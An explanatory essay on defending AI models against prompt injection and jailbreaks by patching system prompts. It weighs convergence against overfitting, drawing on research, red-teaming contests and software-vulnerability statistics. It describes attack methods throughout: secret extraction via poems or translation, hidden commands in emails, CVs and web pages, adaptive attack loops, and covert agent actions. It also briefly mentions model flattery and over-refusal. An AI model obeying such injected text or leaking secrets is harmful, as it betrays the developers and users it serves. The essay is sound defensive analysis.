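# What defenders learn and miss when they patch prompts after seeing attacks

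## How prompts are attacked and patched

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer writes for an assistant. The language model behind the assistant reads them before anything from users or outside sources. The same model can work as a shop's helpdesk or as a tutor, depending largely on its system prompt. Some people attack these assistants by writing text meant to make them break their instructions. Developers often respond with a prompt patch, which adds or rewords an instruction in the system prompt to stop an observed attack. People still disagree about whether a long run of such patches makes an assistant secure or only stops the attacks its developer has already seen.

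Developers use system prompts to specify context, output format, personality, content policies and safety countermeasures, among other things, according to *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its own system prompts. The instructions in its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) range from when to use bullet points to how to answer someone in distress, and they include a flat ban on writing malware. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (Breunig, 2025) put the Claude 4 prompt at about 23,000 tokens, more than a tenth of all the text the model could take in at once. But models don't always follow these instructions. Mu and colleagues found that they often lose track of the relevant rule or fail to resolve a conflict between the developer's instructions and the user's.

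### One stream of text

Attackers exploit the way programs combine text from different sources into one prompt. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example from an open-source project. The prompt template opens with the developer's instruction to pick a link from a list of search results, followed by slots for the user's query and the Google results, and ends with an instruction about the form of the answer. When the program runs, it fills in the slots and sends everything to the model as a single piece of text, which mixes the developer's instructions with a query written by a user and results written by strangers who run websites.

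Chat assistants add role tags to this stream to mark whether each stretch of text comes from the system prompt, the user, the assistant or a tool (a web page that the assistant has fetched counts as tool text). Companies then train their models to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command", under which the model should follow the instruction with the higher authority when two conflict, and no developer or user can override OpenAI's hard rules. OpenAI presents this partly as a target and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet it.

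The tags are just more text in the same stream. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. Attackers once slipped commands into web forms, and databases ran them. Programmers fixed that by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each next token from all the text so far.

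In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how badly models confuse the sources of their text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' text inside tool tags. Across four models, the style of the text outweighed its label, and the classifier still rated the text as 76–88% likely to be the user's and never more than 20% likely to be a tool's.

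Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can take actions such as running commands) upload a secret file, the attack success rate rose from 2% when the hidden command registered least as user text to 70% when it registered most. Only the framing of the command varied. The four models in the classifier experiments were of modest size, and larger ones may do better. The later a passage appeared in the text, the less the models registered it as part of the system prompt, and extra system tags did not help. This matters for patching because every added instruction makes a prompt longer.

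### Injections and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text written to make a model act against its developer's or user's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it sits in an email, web page or file that the model reads. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in theirs telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter may never see the line. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more harmful version, in which a user asks for a summary of unread emails and one of the emails gets the model to forward the user's private messages to the attacker.

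A jailbreak targets the safety rules that the model's maker has trained into it, such as a refusal to help with weapons. Shi and colleagues count a jailbreak as one type of direct prompt injection, but Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, insists that the two are different. He says an injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while a jailbreak does not. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, from maxime.sh, reprints his definition.

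Who made the rule matters for patching. If a shop tells its assistant to keep a discount code secret, the rule exists only in the shop's system prompt. Nothing in the model's training marks the code as dangerous, so keeping it secret depends mostly on how the prompt is worded.

### The patch cycle

AI companies constantly patch their own prompts, mostly for reasons unrelated to attackers. Breunig, who compares successive versions of Claude's prompts, calls the short additions made this way hot-fixes. Claude 4's prompt, for example, gained an instruction not to open a reply with flattery. Breunig traces it to an episode about a month earlier, when an OpenAI model had become embarrassingly flattering. By then, he says, it was too late for Anthropic to train the habit out of its own new model. The hot-fixes from the previous prompt had disappeared, apparently because training now addressed the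 same problems. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, found the same pattern in a ban on the word "honestly". Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares a system prompt to a collection of warning signs, each of which hints at something that once went wrong.

Developers can patch a prompt quickly because they don't have to retrain the model, and patches can reduce failures. Anthropic reported that updates to the system prompt "largely dealt with" some lapses by its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in conversations about self-harm and in child safety. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for unwanted behaviours in Claude models. Repeating the search with Anthropic's published prompts in place produced a much lower failure rate, though not zero. However, these patches addressed the models' own habits, and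 attackers, unlike habits, change in response to a patch.

An invented example shows what happens then. A shop runs an assistant whose system prompt contains a staff discount code, so that the assistant can apply it to staff orders, and an instruction never to tell customers what it is. The cycle goes like this:

1. Someone notices an attack. A customer has asked for a poem about the shop's special offers, and the code appears in the last verse.
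2. The developer guesses why it worked. Perhaps the model did not treat writing a poem as "telling" anyone anything. Perhaps the playful tone made the difference. The transcript fits both guesses.
3. The developer adds an instruction: the assistant must not write poems.
4. The developer replays the old attack, and the assistant declines.
5. The new prompt goes live.

A week later, another customer asks the assistant to translate its instructions. The assistant reveals the code in the middle of a French sentence, and the developer has to start over.

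The replay in step 4 is weak evidence that the patch works, because it tests only the attack the patch was written to stop. Many teams could not easily run even that test. When Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to check whether documented prompt changes had had their intended effect, only 7 of 101 projects had usable test cases or example inputs.

"No poems" is a narrow patch. It blocks one form of the attack but not others, such as translation, and it also makes the assistant refuse a customer who wants a verse for a birthday card. Rejecting harmless requests because they resemble attacks is called over-refusal. A broad patch would forbid the assistant from giving out the code in any form, whatever the task. This covers translation even before anyone has thought of it, provided that the model recognises a translated or disguised code as the code. Narrow rules rely less on the model's judgement,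 which is one reason people write them.

Real prompts mix rules against specific workarounds with broader tests. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 has a rule against reproducing song lyrics that names specific workarounds, such as asking for only the chorus or pasting in a song line by line as one's own. The rule on artwork that follows also has a broad test, which is that Claude should judge a request by the overall picture it would produce. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) shows that both rules were new in that version and suspects that a music publishers' lawsuit prompted the one on lyrics.

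This cycle began soon after chatbots became public. In February 2023 a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, used a direct injection to make Microsoft's Bing Chat print its hidden system prompt, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Microsoft disabled the method, but Liu then found another, according to Neowin's *The new Bing chatbot is tricked into revealing its code name Sydney*. Microsoft may have patched the prompt or changed the software around it.

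### How to tell convergence from overfitting

One case of an attack succeeding again after a patch cannot settle whether patching works, because a second success is expected early on. Tracking how success rates change as patches accumulate, and for which attacks, is more useful. An attack family is a group of attacks that work for the same reason but are worded differently. Testers can use these families to choose three sets of attacks to try on each version of the prompt.

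| Attacks tried on the patched prompt | In the shop example | Success rate if patching converges | Success rate if patches overfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks already seen | The original poem request | Near zero | Near zero |
| New members of a known family | A request for a song or a limerick | Falls to a low level and stays there | Falls somewhat, or hardly at all |
| New families | Translation, before anyone at the shop has seen it | Falls to a low level and stays there | Stays about where it was |

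Convergence means that, as patches accumulate, the success rate of new attacks made with a fixed amount of effort falls to a low level and stays there. Overfitting means that a patch stops the attacks it was written for but does much less against new ones. The shop's developer looked only at the top row of the table, which isn't enough to distinguish convergence from overfitting.

Both can be true for a while. A developer who writes only overfitted patches could still run out of attacks to patch if there are only a few dozen families, but not if the number of families is practically unlimited. Sorting attacks into families is also a judgement. If the poem and the translation both work because the model does not treat rewriting a text as revealing it, they belong to one family, and the developer's guess in step 2 missed the reason.

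"Fixed effort" has to specify the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting through in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in a hundred. Since a discount code needs to leak only once, a shop that reports "1%" without the number of attempts has left out most of what a reader needs to judge the risk.

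*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a public contest in red-teaming, which is attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts at indirect injection against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. None was perfectly secure, but with so many attempts, a model could fail at least once even if each attempt had a low chance of success. CAISI also found that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, a difference that is lost when a summary says only that every model failed.

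### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the defence. The developer's replay of the poem is static, and so is any published list of known injections. Held-out attacks, which the people writing the patch have not seen, are a stricter test because they measure whether the patch works beyond the examples it was based on. But a held-out attack can still be static if nobody uses its failure to revise it.

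An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises after observing how the defence responds. In the shop, a customer who is refused a poem learns that poems are now off limits and asks for something else. Software can do the same at scale. Shi and colleagues test Google's Gemini models this way, assuming an attacker who knows neither the victim's private data nor the exact request. The attacker therefore invents a set of practice conversations with made-up secrets, tries one piece of injected text on all of them, counts the failures and revises the text to reduce them. The final measure is how often the text works on conversations outside the practice set. Many defences that did well against the team's static attacks failed after small revisions of this kind.

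Ye and colleagues explain this by arguing that current defences rely mostly on an injected command's resemblance to attacks the model has met before, so a new phrasing may get through. If the model resisted the command because it registered the text as coming from a web page, the phrasing should not matter. David C makes a similar point about filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always reword the request. A ban on poems has the same limitation, but an instruction about the code itself at least does not depend on the form the attacker chooses.

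Some people expect patching to converge, because they think attacks fall into a limited number of families that well-written instructions will eventually cover. Others think it overfits, with each patch stopping little beyond the examples its author was working from, so that a long list of patches is mostly a record of past attacks. Still others see patching as permanent upkeep, like maintaining a spam filter, and expect each patch to help for a while before attackers move on.

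## The case that repeated patching converges

The case for convergence depends on attackers having a limited number of tricks, even if they can word each one in many ways. If each patch stops a whole family of attacks, attackers have fewer working tricks after every patch.

It also helps that attackers tend to find the easy weaknesses first, because early patches then stop most of the attempts that would have succeeded. Suppose that three families account for 70% of the attempts that would get the code out of an unpatched assistant, and that sixty rare families account for 0.5% each. Three good patches stop 70% of those attempts. Anyone who still wants the code has to find one of the rare approaches, which takes more tries or more skill. The developer doesn't have to find every weakness, only enough of them that finding another takes more effort than a staff discount is worth.

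*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a scheme for testing models against jailbreaks, gives some support to the idea of a limited stock. It treats a jailbreak as a combination of reusable techniques, such as setting up a persona, appealing to a false authority or encoding the text. Thirty techniques make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. A developer can cover all of these with 30 patches if each patch disables one technique wherever it appears, but needs thousands if each patch blocks only the combination in the log. *AI Security Leaderboard* does not claim that the stock is fixed, and it calls the space of jailbreaks "large and evolving".

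### Who defends it

No one appears to defend the full version of the argument, in which patching eventually leaves no attacks that work on an assistant. Companies whose business is finding and fixing attacks defend a weaker version, in which attacks never run out but come to require more resources.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to attack an assistant that operates a web browser. The attacker can test an injection in a simulator, read the assistant's reasoning and revise the text before using it. In one case it planted an email that made the assistant send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the assistant on the successful attacks and adjusts other defences, including the safety instructions in its prompt. The company expects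 this loop to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly", but says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It gives no figures for the increase.

Microsoft's AI red team takes a similar position in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). It recommends "break-fix cycles", repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used to train its Phi-3 models. The team rules out complete security on theoretical grounds, because if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. But defenders can make attacks harder. The team expects prompt injections to follow the same course as buffer overflows, which still exist but are much less of a problem than in the early 2000s. A buffer overflow is a programming error that let attackers take over a computer by sending a program more data than it had set aside room for.

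That comparison is less encouraging for prompt patching than it sounds, because the team itself credits layered defences and safer design, as well as individual fixes, with bringing buffer overflows under control.

### Do software bugs run out?

Security researchers argued over the same question about ordinary software twenty years ago. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether all the work of finding and patching vulnerabilities was leaving fewer of them to find. His reasoning was that if people draw vulnerabilities at random from a fixed pool, and each find leads to a fix, the rate of discovery should fall in proportion to what is left. This gives an exponential decline:

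rate(*t*) = *N* *b* e^(−*bt*)

Here *N* is the number of vulnerabilities at release and *b* is the rate at which people find any given one. If the number of vulnerabilities is practically unlimited, the overall rate of discovery stays flat.

Rescorla took his data from ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities, and studied programs with at least 20 entries. He looked closely at four of them: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a reliable decline in discoveries after release. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

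When Rescorla pooled all 1,391 usable vulnerabilities, the rate of discovery fell over time. His paper gives the half-life as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, while the fitted exponential implies 2.8. But pooling exaggerates the decline, because the study ended before anyone could find bugs late in the life of recently released programs. Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out the possibility that the supply of vulnerabilities was not shrinking at all.

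Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered him with better data on a single system. They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers were known for putting security first, through fifteen versions over 7.5 years. ICAT does not reliably record when a bug entered a program, so they traced each one back through the source code by hand. Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were "foundational", meaning they were already there when the study began.

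Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven standard models of how software becomes more reliable, and only one fitted acceptably. It estimated that the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities. Depletion was slow, since half of the old vulnerabilities that people found took at least 2.6 years to find. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, an earlier analysis by Ozment, had suggested a faster decline, which the larger data set corrected.

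The two studies may have disagreed because their software came from different developers, and OpenBSD is close to a best case. Sample size doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Rescorla had 111 vulnerabilities for Windows NT and 106 for Solaris, more than the 87 from OpenBSD. Errors in ICAT probably don't explain it either, since Rescorla argued that most of them would make bugs look younger and so create a false decline. The number of people looking for bugs may also have changed. Neither study could measure search effort, so a rate could stay flat because more people were searching, or fall because they had lost interest. People who test prompts can avoid this problem by giving every tester the same number of attempts on each version.

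Later work supported depletion. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and found that both became more secure, although newer code was not necessarily safer.

In 2026, Firefox's developers used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search their code for vulnerabilities. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the model found 271, which the team fixed in a single release. An earlier search with a weaker Claude model had led to 22 security fixes. Mozilla concludes that ordinary software can run out of defects, writing that "The defects are finite". The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* attributes this view to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

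The 271 fixes show that defenders with a powerful searcher can clear a large part of the pool of bugs quickly. They also show that a pool can look fairly empty to one set of searchers and still hold hundreds of bugs that a better set would find. Mozilla's reason for thinking that the bugs are finite does not apply to prompts. Programmers build Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether each part is correct. Nobody designed the inside of a language model that way, and a developer who patches a prompt cannot repair the faulty part of the model.

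### Estimating what is left

A developer with a log of attacks can estimate how often new families will turn up. The method, the Good-Turing estimate, goes back to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma codes during the Second World War. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour like a species that a biologist might or might not have seen yet. The estimate is

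*U* = *f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of attacks in the log, *f*₁ is the number of families seen exactly once, and *U* is the chance that the next attack belongs to a family not yet in the log.

Suppose the shop has logged 200 attacks, and 14 of them belong to families seen only once. The chance that the next attack comes from an unseen family is then about 14/200, or 7%. This is because if the shop removed one attack from the log at random, there would be a 14 in 200 chance that the other 199 included nothing from its family. The next attack is in nearly the same position as the removed one, provided that it comes from the same mix of attackers. At that rate, the shop should expect about 14 more attacks (200/14) before it meets a new family.

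Judging convergence requires knowing how the estimate changes as the log grows. The table compares two invented shops. One faces a limited number of attack families. At the other, 7% of attacks are always one-offs.

| Attacks logged | Limited stock: families seen once | Limited stock: estimate | Endless one-offs: families seen once | Endless one-offs: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 7% | 14 | 7% |
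| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 70 | 7% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 350 | 7% |

After 200 attacks the shops look identical, and telling them apart takes a longer log. Small logs also give imprecise estimates. *STADS* cites a proof that the mean squared error is less than 1/*n*, so the typical error is at most about 7 percentage points for 200 attacks and 1.4 for 5,000. The actual error is often smaller.

A new family is not the same as a successful attack. If attacks from families that the shop has already patched succeed at rate *s*, and attacks from unseen families succeed at rate *r*, the overall attack success rate per attempt is

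(1 − *U*) *s* + *U* *r*

Suppose *s* is 1% and *r* is 60%. With *U* at 7%, about 5.1% of attempts succeed, most of them from unseen families. With *U* at 0.2%, the rate falls to about 1.1%, and nearly all the remaining successes are attacks that get through old patches. At that point, the shop needs better patches, because collecting more attacks hardly helps.

The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts the logged attacks into families. If attacks are sorted by exact wording, almost every one is unique and the estimate is close to 100%, but it drops to zero if they all go under the single label "tried to get the code". *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises this objection to a related method, which ecologists use to count the fish in a lake by catching two samples. It is often unclear whether two crashes found by automated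 tests have the same cause, and the tests are also not independent of one another. For prompts, a sensible rule is to put two attacks in the same family only if the same patch stops both.

### What has to be true

The argument that repeated patching converges depends on four assumptions: future attacks resemble past ones, each patch blocks a whole family of attacks, patches do not undo each other, and the model stays the same.

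Good-Turing is reliable only to the extent that future attacks resemble the ones in the log. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. The log can also mislead if the people or programs behind it keep repeating themselves. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that two automated tools for indirect injection, PISmith and RL-Hammer, tend to settle on one strategy that works and rephrase it for task after task. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and RL-Hammer found 4,282, but Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that both collections stopped gaining much variety early on.

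A Good-Turing estimate from either collection would probably have been low. Yet after He and colleagues retrained the model on the attacks, the strongest of three unseen attacks still succeeded in 47.5% of 40 test scenarios against the model trained on the larger collection, and in 27.5% against the other. The researchers chose those scenarios because they were known weak spots, so the rates overstate the everyday risk. Still, the results show that a log can contain few new families just because the search got stuck.

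A developer can check this assumption by splitting the log by date, making the estimate from the older part, and comparing it with the share of new families in the newer part. Attacks from people who have never seen the log are a harder test. Counting the strategies in large public collections of attacks, such as the one from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack each other's prompts, can show whether the same few families recur.

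*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that one fix can stop a family of attacks. The researchers took six jailbreak strategies and gave each defence as little as one successful example per strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each for the defence to learn from. The best defence, a retrained classifier that screens incoming messages, cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks using the same strategies. It cut the rate by 93.6% on altered versions, such as requests in a cipher that the examples had not used. However, a classifier is not a prompt patch, and every altered version belonged to a strategy already covered by the examples.

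The closest thing to a prompt patch in that experiment was defensive text, also written by a language model, that the system added to the end of each user message. It reduced successful attacks too, and sometimes worked better on the altered attacks than on the originals, though the classifier did best overall. Developers can test their own patch by comparing how often held-out attacks from the same family succeed with and without it. Total successes fell in LLMail-Inject, a public contest to hijack an email assistant, but that is weaker evidence because the total does not show which families the patches stopped.

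A new patch may weaken an earlier one. Rescorla assumed that software patches never add new vulnerabilities, though he knew this was generous. Microsoft's red team warns that fixes to AI systems can introduce new risks. Prompt patches seem especially prone to this because the model processes all its instructions together. If a complaint led the shop to add a rule telling its assistant to be open about its instructions, that rule could weaken the one about the code. Defenders can test for this by replaying the whole log after every patch, along with a set of harmless requests, and looking for old attacks that work again.

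The model is the least stable part of the system. The number of old vulnerabilities in OpenBSD could shrink because the old code stayed in place, with at least 61% of the final version unchanged after 7.5 years. Even so, 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities arrived with later code. A developer who switches to a new model replaces everything that interprets the prompt in one step. Some weaknesses may disappear, others may appear, and a patch that relied on how the old model interpreted a sentence may stop working. Running the same prompt and attacks on both models before switching would show how much of the earlier patching still works.

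## The case that patching overfits to known attacks

Patching converges only if future attacks resemble past ones. People who think patching overfits doubt that they will, because attackers choose their attacks after seeing the defence instead of drawing them at random from a fixed list.

### The attacker moves second

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues make this argument most forcefully in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They write that many defences start from specific examples of attacks and count on the model to generalise from them. But collections of known attacks are small, which creates "a high risk of overfitting", and because attackers can try anything, "real attacks will inevitably be out of distribution", meaning they will differ from the ones the defender learned from. Overfitting does less harm in other uses of machine learning. For example, a program that reads handwritten postcodes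 can be useful even if it has learned its examples too closely, because people don't change their handwriting to defeat it.

The same researchers apply this to prompts. At first, developers added short instructions that switched off a feature such as web browsing, and attackers quickly learned to write instructions that switched it back on. Developers have since written longer and more carefully tuned prompts. The researchers think these prompts "can block a fixed set of adversarial inputs" but do not generalise.

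Shi and colleagues say something similar about training a Gemini model on attacks that worked against its predecessors. They say the model may fail against unseen attacks, even in the same scenario, because of "the limited coverage of manually-crafted attacks". A prompt patch usually starts from even fewer examples, and the shop's developer had only one. But the Gemini team responded by automatically generating much more varied attacks, so it evidently thinks defenders can reduce the problem.

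A patch also changes which attacks arrive next. The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next attack comes from the same mix as the log, but attackers who notice that a familiar approach no longer works will drop it. Suppose the shop estimates that 7% of attacks come from unseen families. If a tenth of the people who would have used a known family switch to an unseen one, the true share is about 16%, and if half switch, it is about 53%. At the earlier success rates of 1% for patched families and 60% for unseen ones, the share of attempts that succeed rises from about 5% to 11% if a tenth switch and 33% if half do.

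The argument also depends on attackers being able to think of a very large number of new approaches. Schulhoff, who ran the early prompt-injection competition HackAPrompt and is one of Nasr's co-authors, puts the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 at a one followed by a million zeroes in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. But this number counts wordings rather than techniques, and one good patch may block billions of ways to ask for a poem. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, say that companies can block particular techniques once someone discovers them, but that an "endless array" of others remains. They don't count techniques either, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether a model immune to prompt injection is possible.

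### Why programmers could fix SQL injection

The National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 post gives a reason to expect that patches will keep leaving gaps. It contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers slip database commands into web forms. According to David C, SQL injection dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

The fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which keeps commands and data separate. A programmer can apply it without having seen an attack, and rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker because the fix does not depend on wording.

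A prompt patch offers no such protection, because it only gives the model more text to interpret. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges, such as access to private files, for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model, and advises restricting what the model can do and not using one where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

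In *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts that began in 2022, Willison (2025) also argues that an SQL injection flaw has a fix that is certain to work, but that developers who respond to a prompt injection with more AI can't know whether they have closed the vulnerability. Willison counts rewording the prompt as more AI.

These arguments show that no prompt patch guarantees protection the way a parameterised query does, but they don't show how many attacks a patch stops. David C accepts that some techniques, such as marking outside text as data, make attacks harder.

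Schulhoff goes further and writes that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". His example is Comet, Perplexity's web browser with an AI assistant. Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that commands hidden in web pages could make Comet send an attacker the user's email address and one-time passwords. Perplexity issued updates, but Brave said they did not fully solve the problem, according to The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser*. Schulhoff says the flaw remained after several rounds of reports and patches. This is only one case, and ordinary bug fixes sometimes fail too. Perplexity may also have changed the software around the model rather than its prompt.

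### What a log of attacks leaves out

A developer who patches from a log can only respond to what the log contains. The shop's developer learned about the poem because someone noticed the code in it. A customer who gets the code and uses it has no reason to report it.

Attackers can also hide their successes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a contest, apparently the same one CAISI analysed, in which participants had to make an agent do something harmful without leaving any clue in its final reply to the user. They succeeded in 8,648 of 272,000 attempts, or about 3%, with rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. A developer who reviewed only the final replies would have missed these attacks. One who also checked the agent's actions, such as the emails it sent, would have been more likely to find them.

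Other attackers practise elsewhere on invented conversations, as in the tests by Shi and colleagues, and submit only the best text. The defender's log then contains one polished message and none of the failed attempts that led to it. The shop's attacker could do much the same with a copy of the assistant built from the same model and a guessed system prompt.

The record is also misleading when people give up. If a customer stops after three refused requests, the patch may have worked, or the customer may have got bored or found a competitor's assistant easier to fool. As with software bug counts, a fall in successful attacks may only mean that fewer people are trying.

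Published attacks do not fill these gaps. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test model safety, notes that researchers prefer to publish new attacks that succeed, and often don't report failed attacks or how much tuning the successful ones needed. Companies may have the opposite bias, emphasising the defences they tested and leaving out attacks they never ran. The survey concludes that neither kind of report is an "unbiased census".

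Finally, a log records an attack's wording but not the reason it worked. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that a defence can easily learn superficial features of attacks instead. They studied models trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless requests. In many such examples, the attack comes late in the prompt. When the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a version of Llama 3 trained this way refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without this training, the model refused 4% of the second questions. Adding one word common in attacks also made trained models refuse more harmless requests, while adding an unrelated technical word did not.

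These were trained models rather than patched prompts, and a person writing a patch can think about why an attack worked. But the shop's developer has the same difficulty, because the same request used both verse and a playful tone. The developer could test the two features separately by replaying the attack with one changed at a time, for example as a solemn poem and then as a playful letter.

In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) argue that defences "overfit to known patterns" because they look at an attack's wording rather than its aim, which is always to add a task that nobody authorised. This argument favours broad patches over narrow ones, but attackers can disguise the unauthorised task. Nasr and colleagues found that some successful attacks presented the harmful action as a routine step needed to complete the user's request.

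### Fifty tries

Even a small gap matters if attackers can keep trying. Willison writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1% until they find it.

Suppose the shop has patched every family in its log, and each new try has a 7% chance of belonging to an unpatched family. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 belongs to an unpatched family is 1 − 0.93^50, or about 97%. But the model may refuse an attack from an unpatched family even without a patch. If such attacks work 60% of the time, each try has a 4.2% chance of success (0.07 × 0.6). If they work 10% of the time, the chance is 0.7%. The table leaves out attacks that get through old patches.

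| Tries | At least one from an unpatched family | At least one success, if 60% of those work | At least one success, if 10% of those work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 30% | 19% | 3% |
| 10 | 52% | 35% | 7% |
| 50 | 97% | 88% | 30% |

Real tries are not independent. Someone who rewords the same idea 50 times may stay within one family of attacks, and then the chance of reaching an unpatched family stays close to 7%. Someone who learns from each refusal and tries something different will do better than the table's figures. Tries by different people also add up, so fifty customers who each try once put a shared discount code at as much risk as one customer who tries fifty times.

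### When fifty tries cost too much

The best reply is that many attackers can't make 50 attempts. They may have little time or money, the developer may notice them, or the shop may ban them after a few failures. Research that finds defences easy to break often sets these limits aside. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power and say they did not set out to measure how hard each defence is to break. Shi and colleagues assume that nobody limits or monitors the attacker's attempts. Convergence is about how often attacks succeed with a fixed amount of effort, so an attack that succeeds with almost unlimited effort does not disprove it.

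Limiting attempts can make a large difference. If the shop bans an account after three refused attacks, and each try has a 4.2% chance of success, an attacker with one account has about a 12% chance of getting the code. An attacker who keeps opening new accounts would need about 24 tries on average, or eight accounts, which is a lot of effort for a staff discount. Monitoring also helps. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed attempts to use the assistant's tools may give an early warning. Willison is generally sceptical of such defences, but he likes OpenAI's plan to watch for new attacks across all its users because it should leave each new attack only a short time to work.

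Schulhoff argues that extra difficulty doesn't deter attackers, saying that participants in his live challenges kept going even when a defence slowed them down. But contests attract persistent people and may pay them to succeed; the one run for Nasr's paper had a $20,000 prize fund. A customer trying to get a discount has less reason to persist and may risk losing an account.

Banning users helps less when attackers can rehearse elsewhere, since the shop can't ban someone for failures it never sees. It also helps less against indirect injection. An attacker can send the same hidden command to thousands of email users, and banning the users whose assistants read it would punish the victims. Bans also require the developer to distinguish attacks from harmless requests, such as a customer asking three times for a birthday poem.

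If a developer can limit attempts, the limits and patches reinforce each other. If patches reduce the chance of success per try from 4.2% to 0.5%, an attacker with three tries succeeds about 1.5% of the time instead of 12%. Without a limit, an attacker has a 22% chance of getting past the patched prompt after 50 tries and a 92% chance after 500.

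## The case that patching is permanent upkeep, as in spam filtering

Limiting attempts works because attackers weigh an attack's cost against its return. The third view of patching also relies on this. It holds that patches stop working over time and developers will always need to write new ones, but that the work is worthwhile as long as it keeps attacks unprofitable.

Suppose that each attempt costs the attacker *c* in time, money or risk, that a success is worth *v*, and that an attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Attacking pays only if

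*p* > *c* / *v*

If a customer values the few minutes an attempt takes at £1, and the staff code would save £20, the attack is worth trying if more than 5% of attempts succeed. The shop only has to keep the success rate below 5%, and this year's patches can do that even if last year's no longer work.

If patching is permanent upkeep, the developer's speed matters. Suppose attackers need 30 days on average to find a way around the latest patch, and the developer needs three days to notice and write another. A working attack then exists for three days in every 33, or about 9% of the time. If the developer also needs 30 days, a working attack exists half the time. A developer who stops patching soon loses the protection, whereas if patching converged on a robust prompt, attackers' success rate would stay low after the patching stopped.

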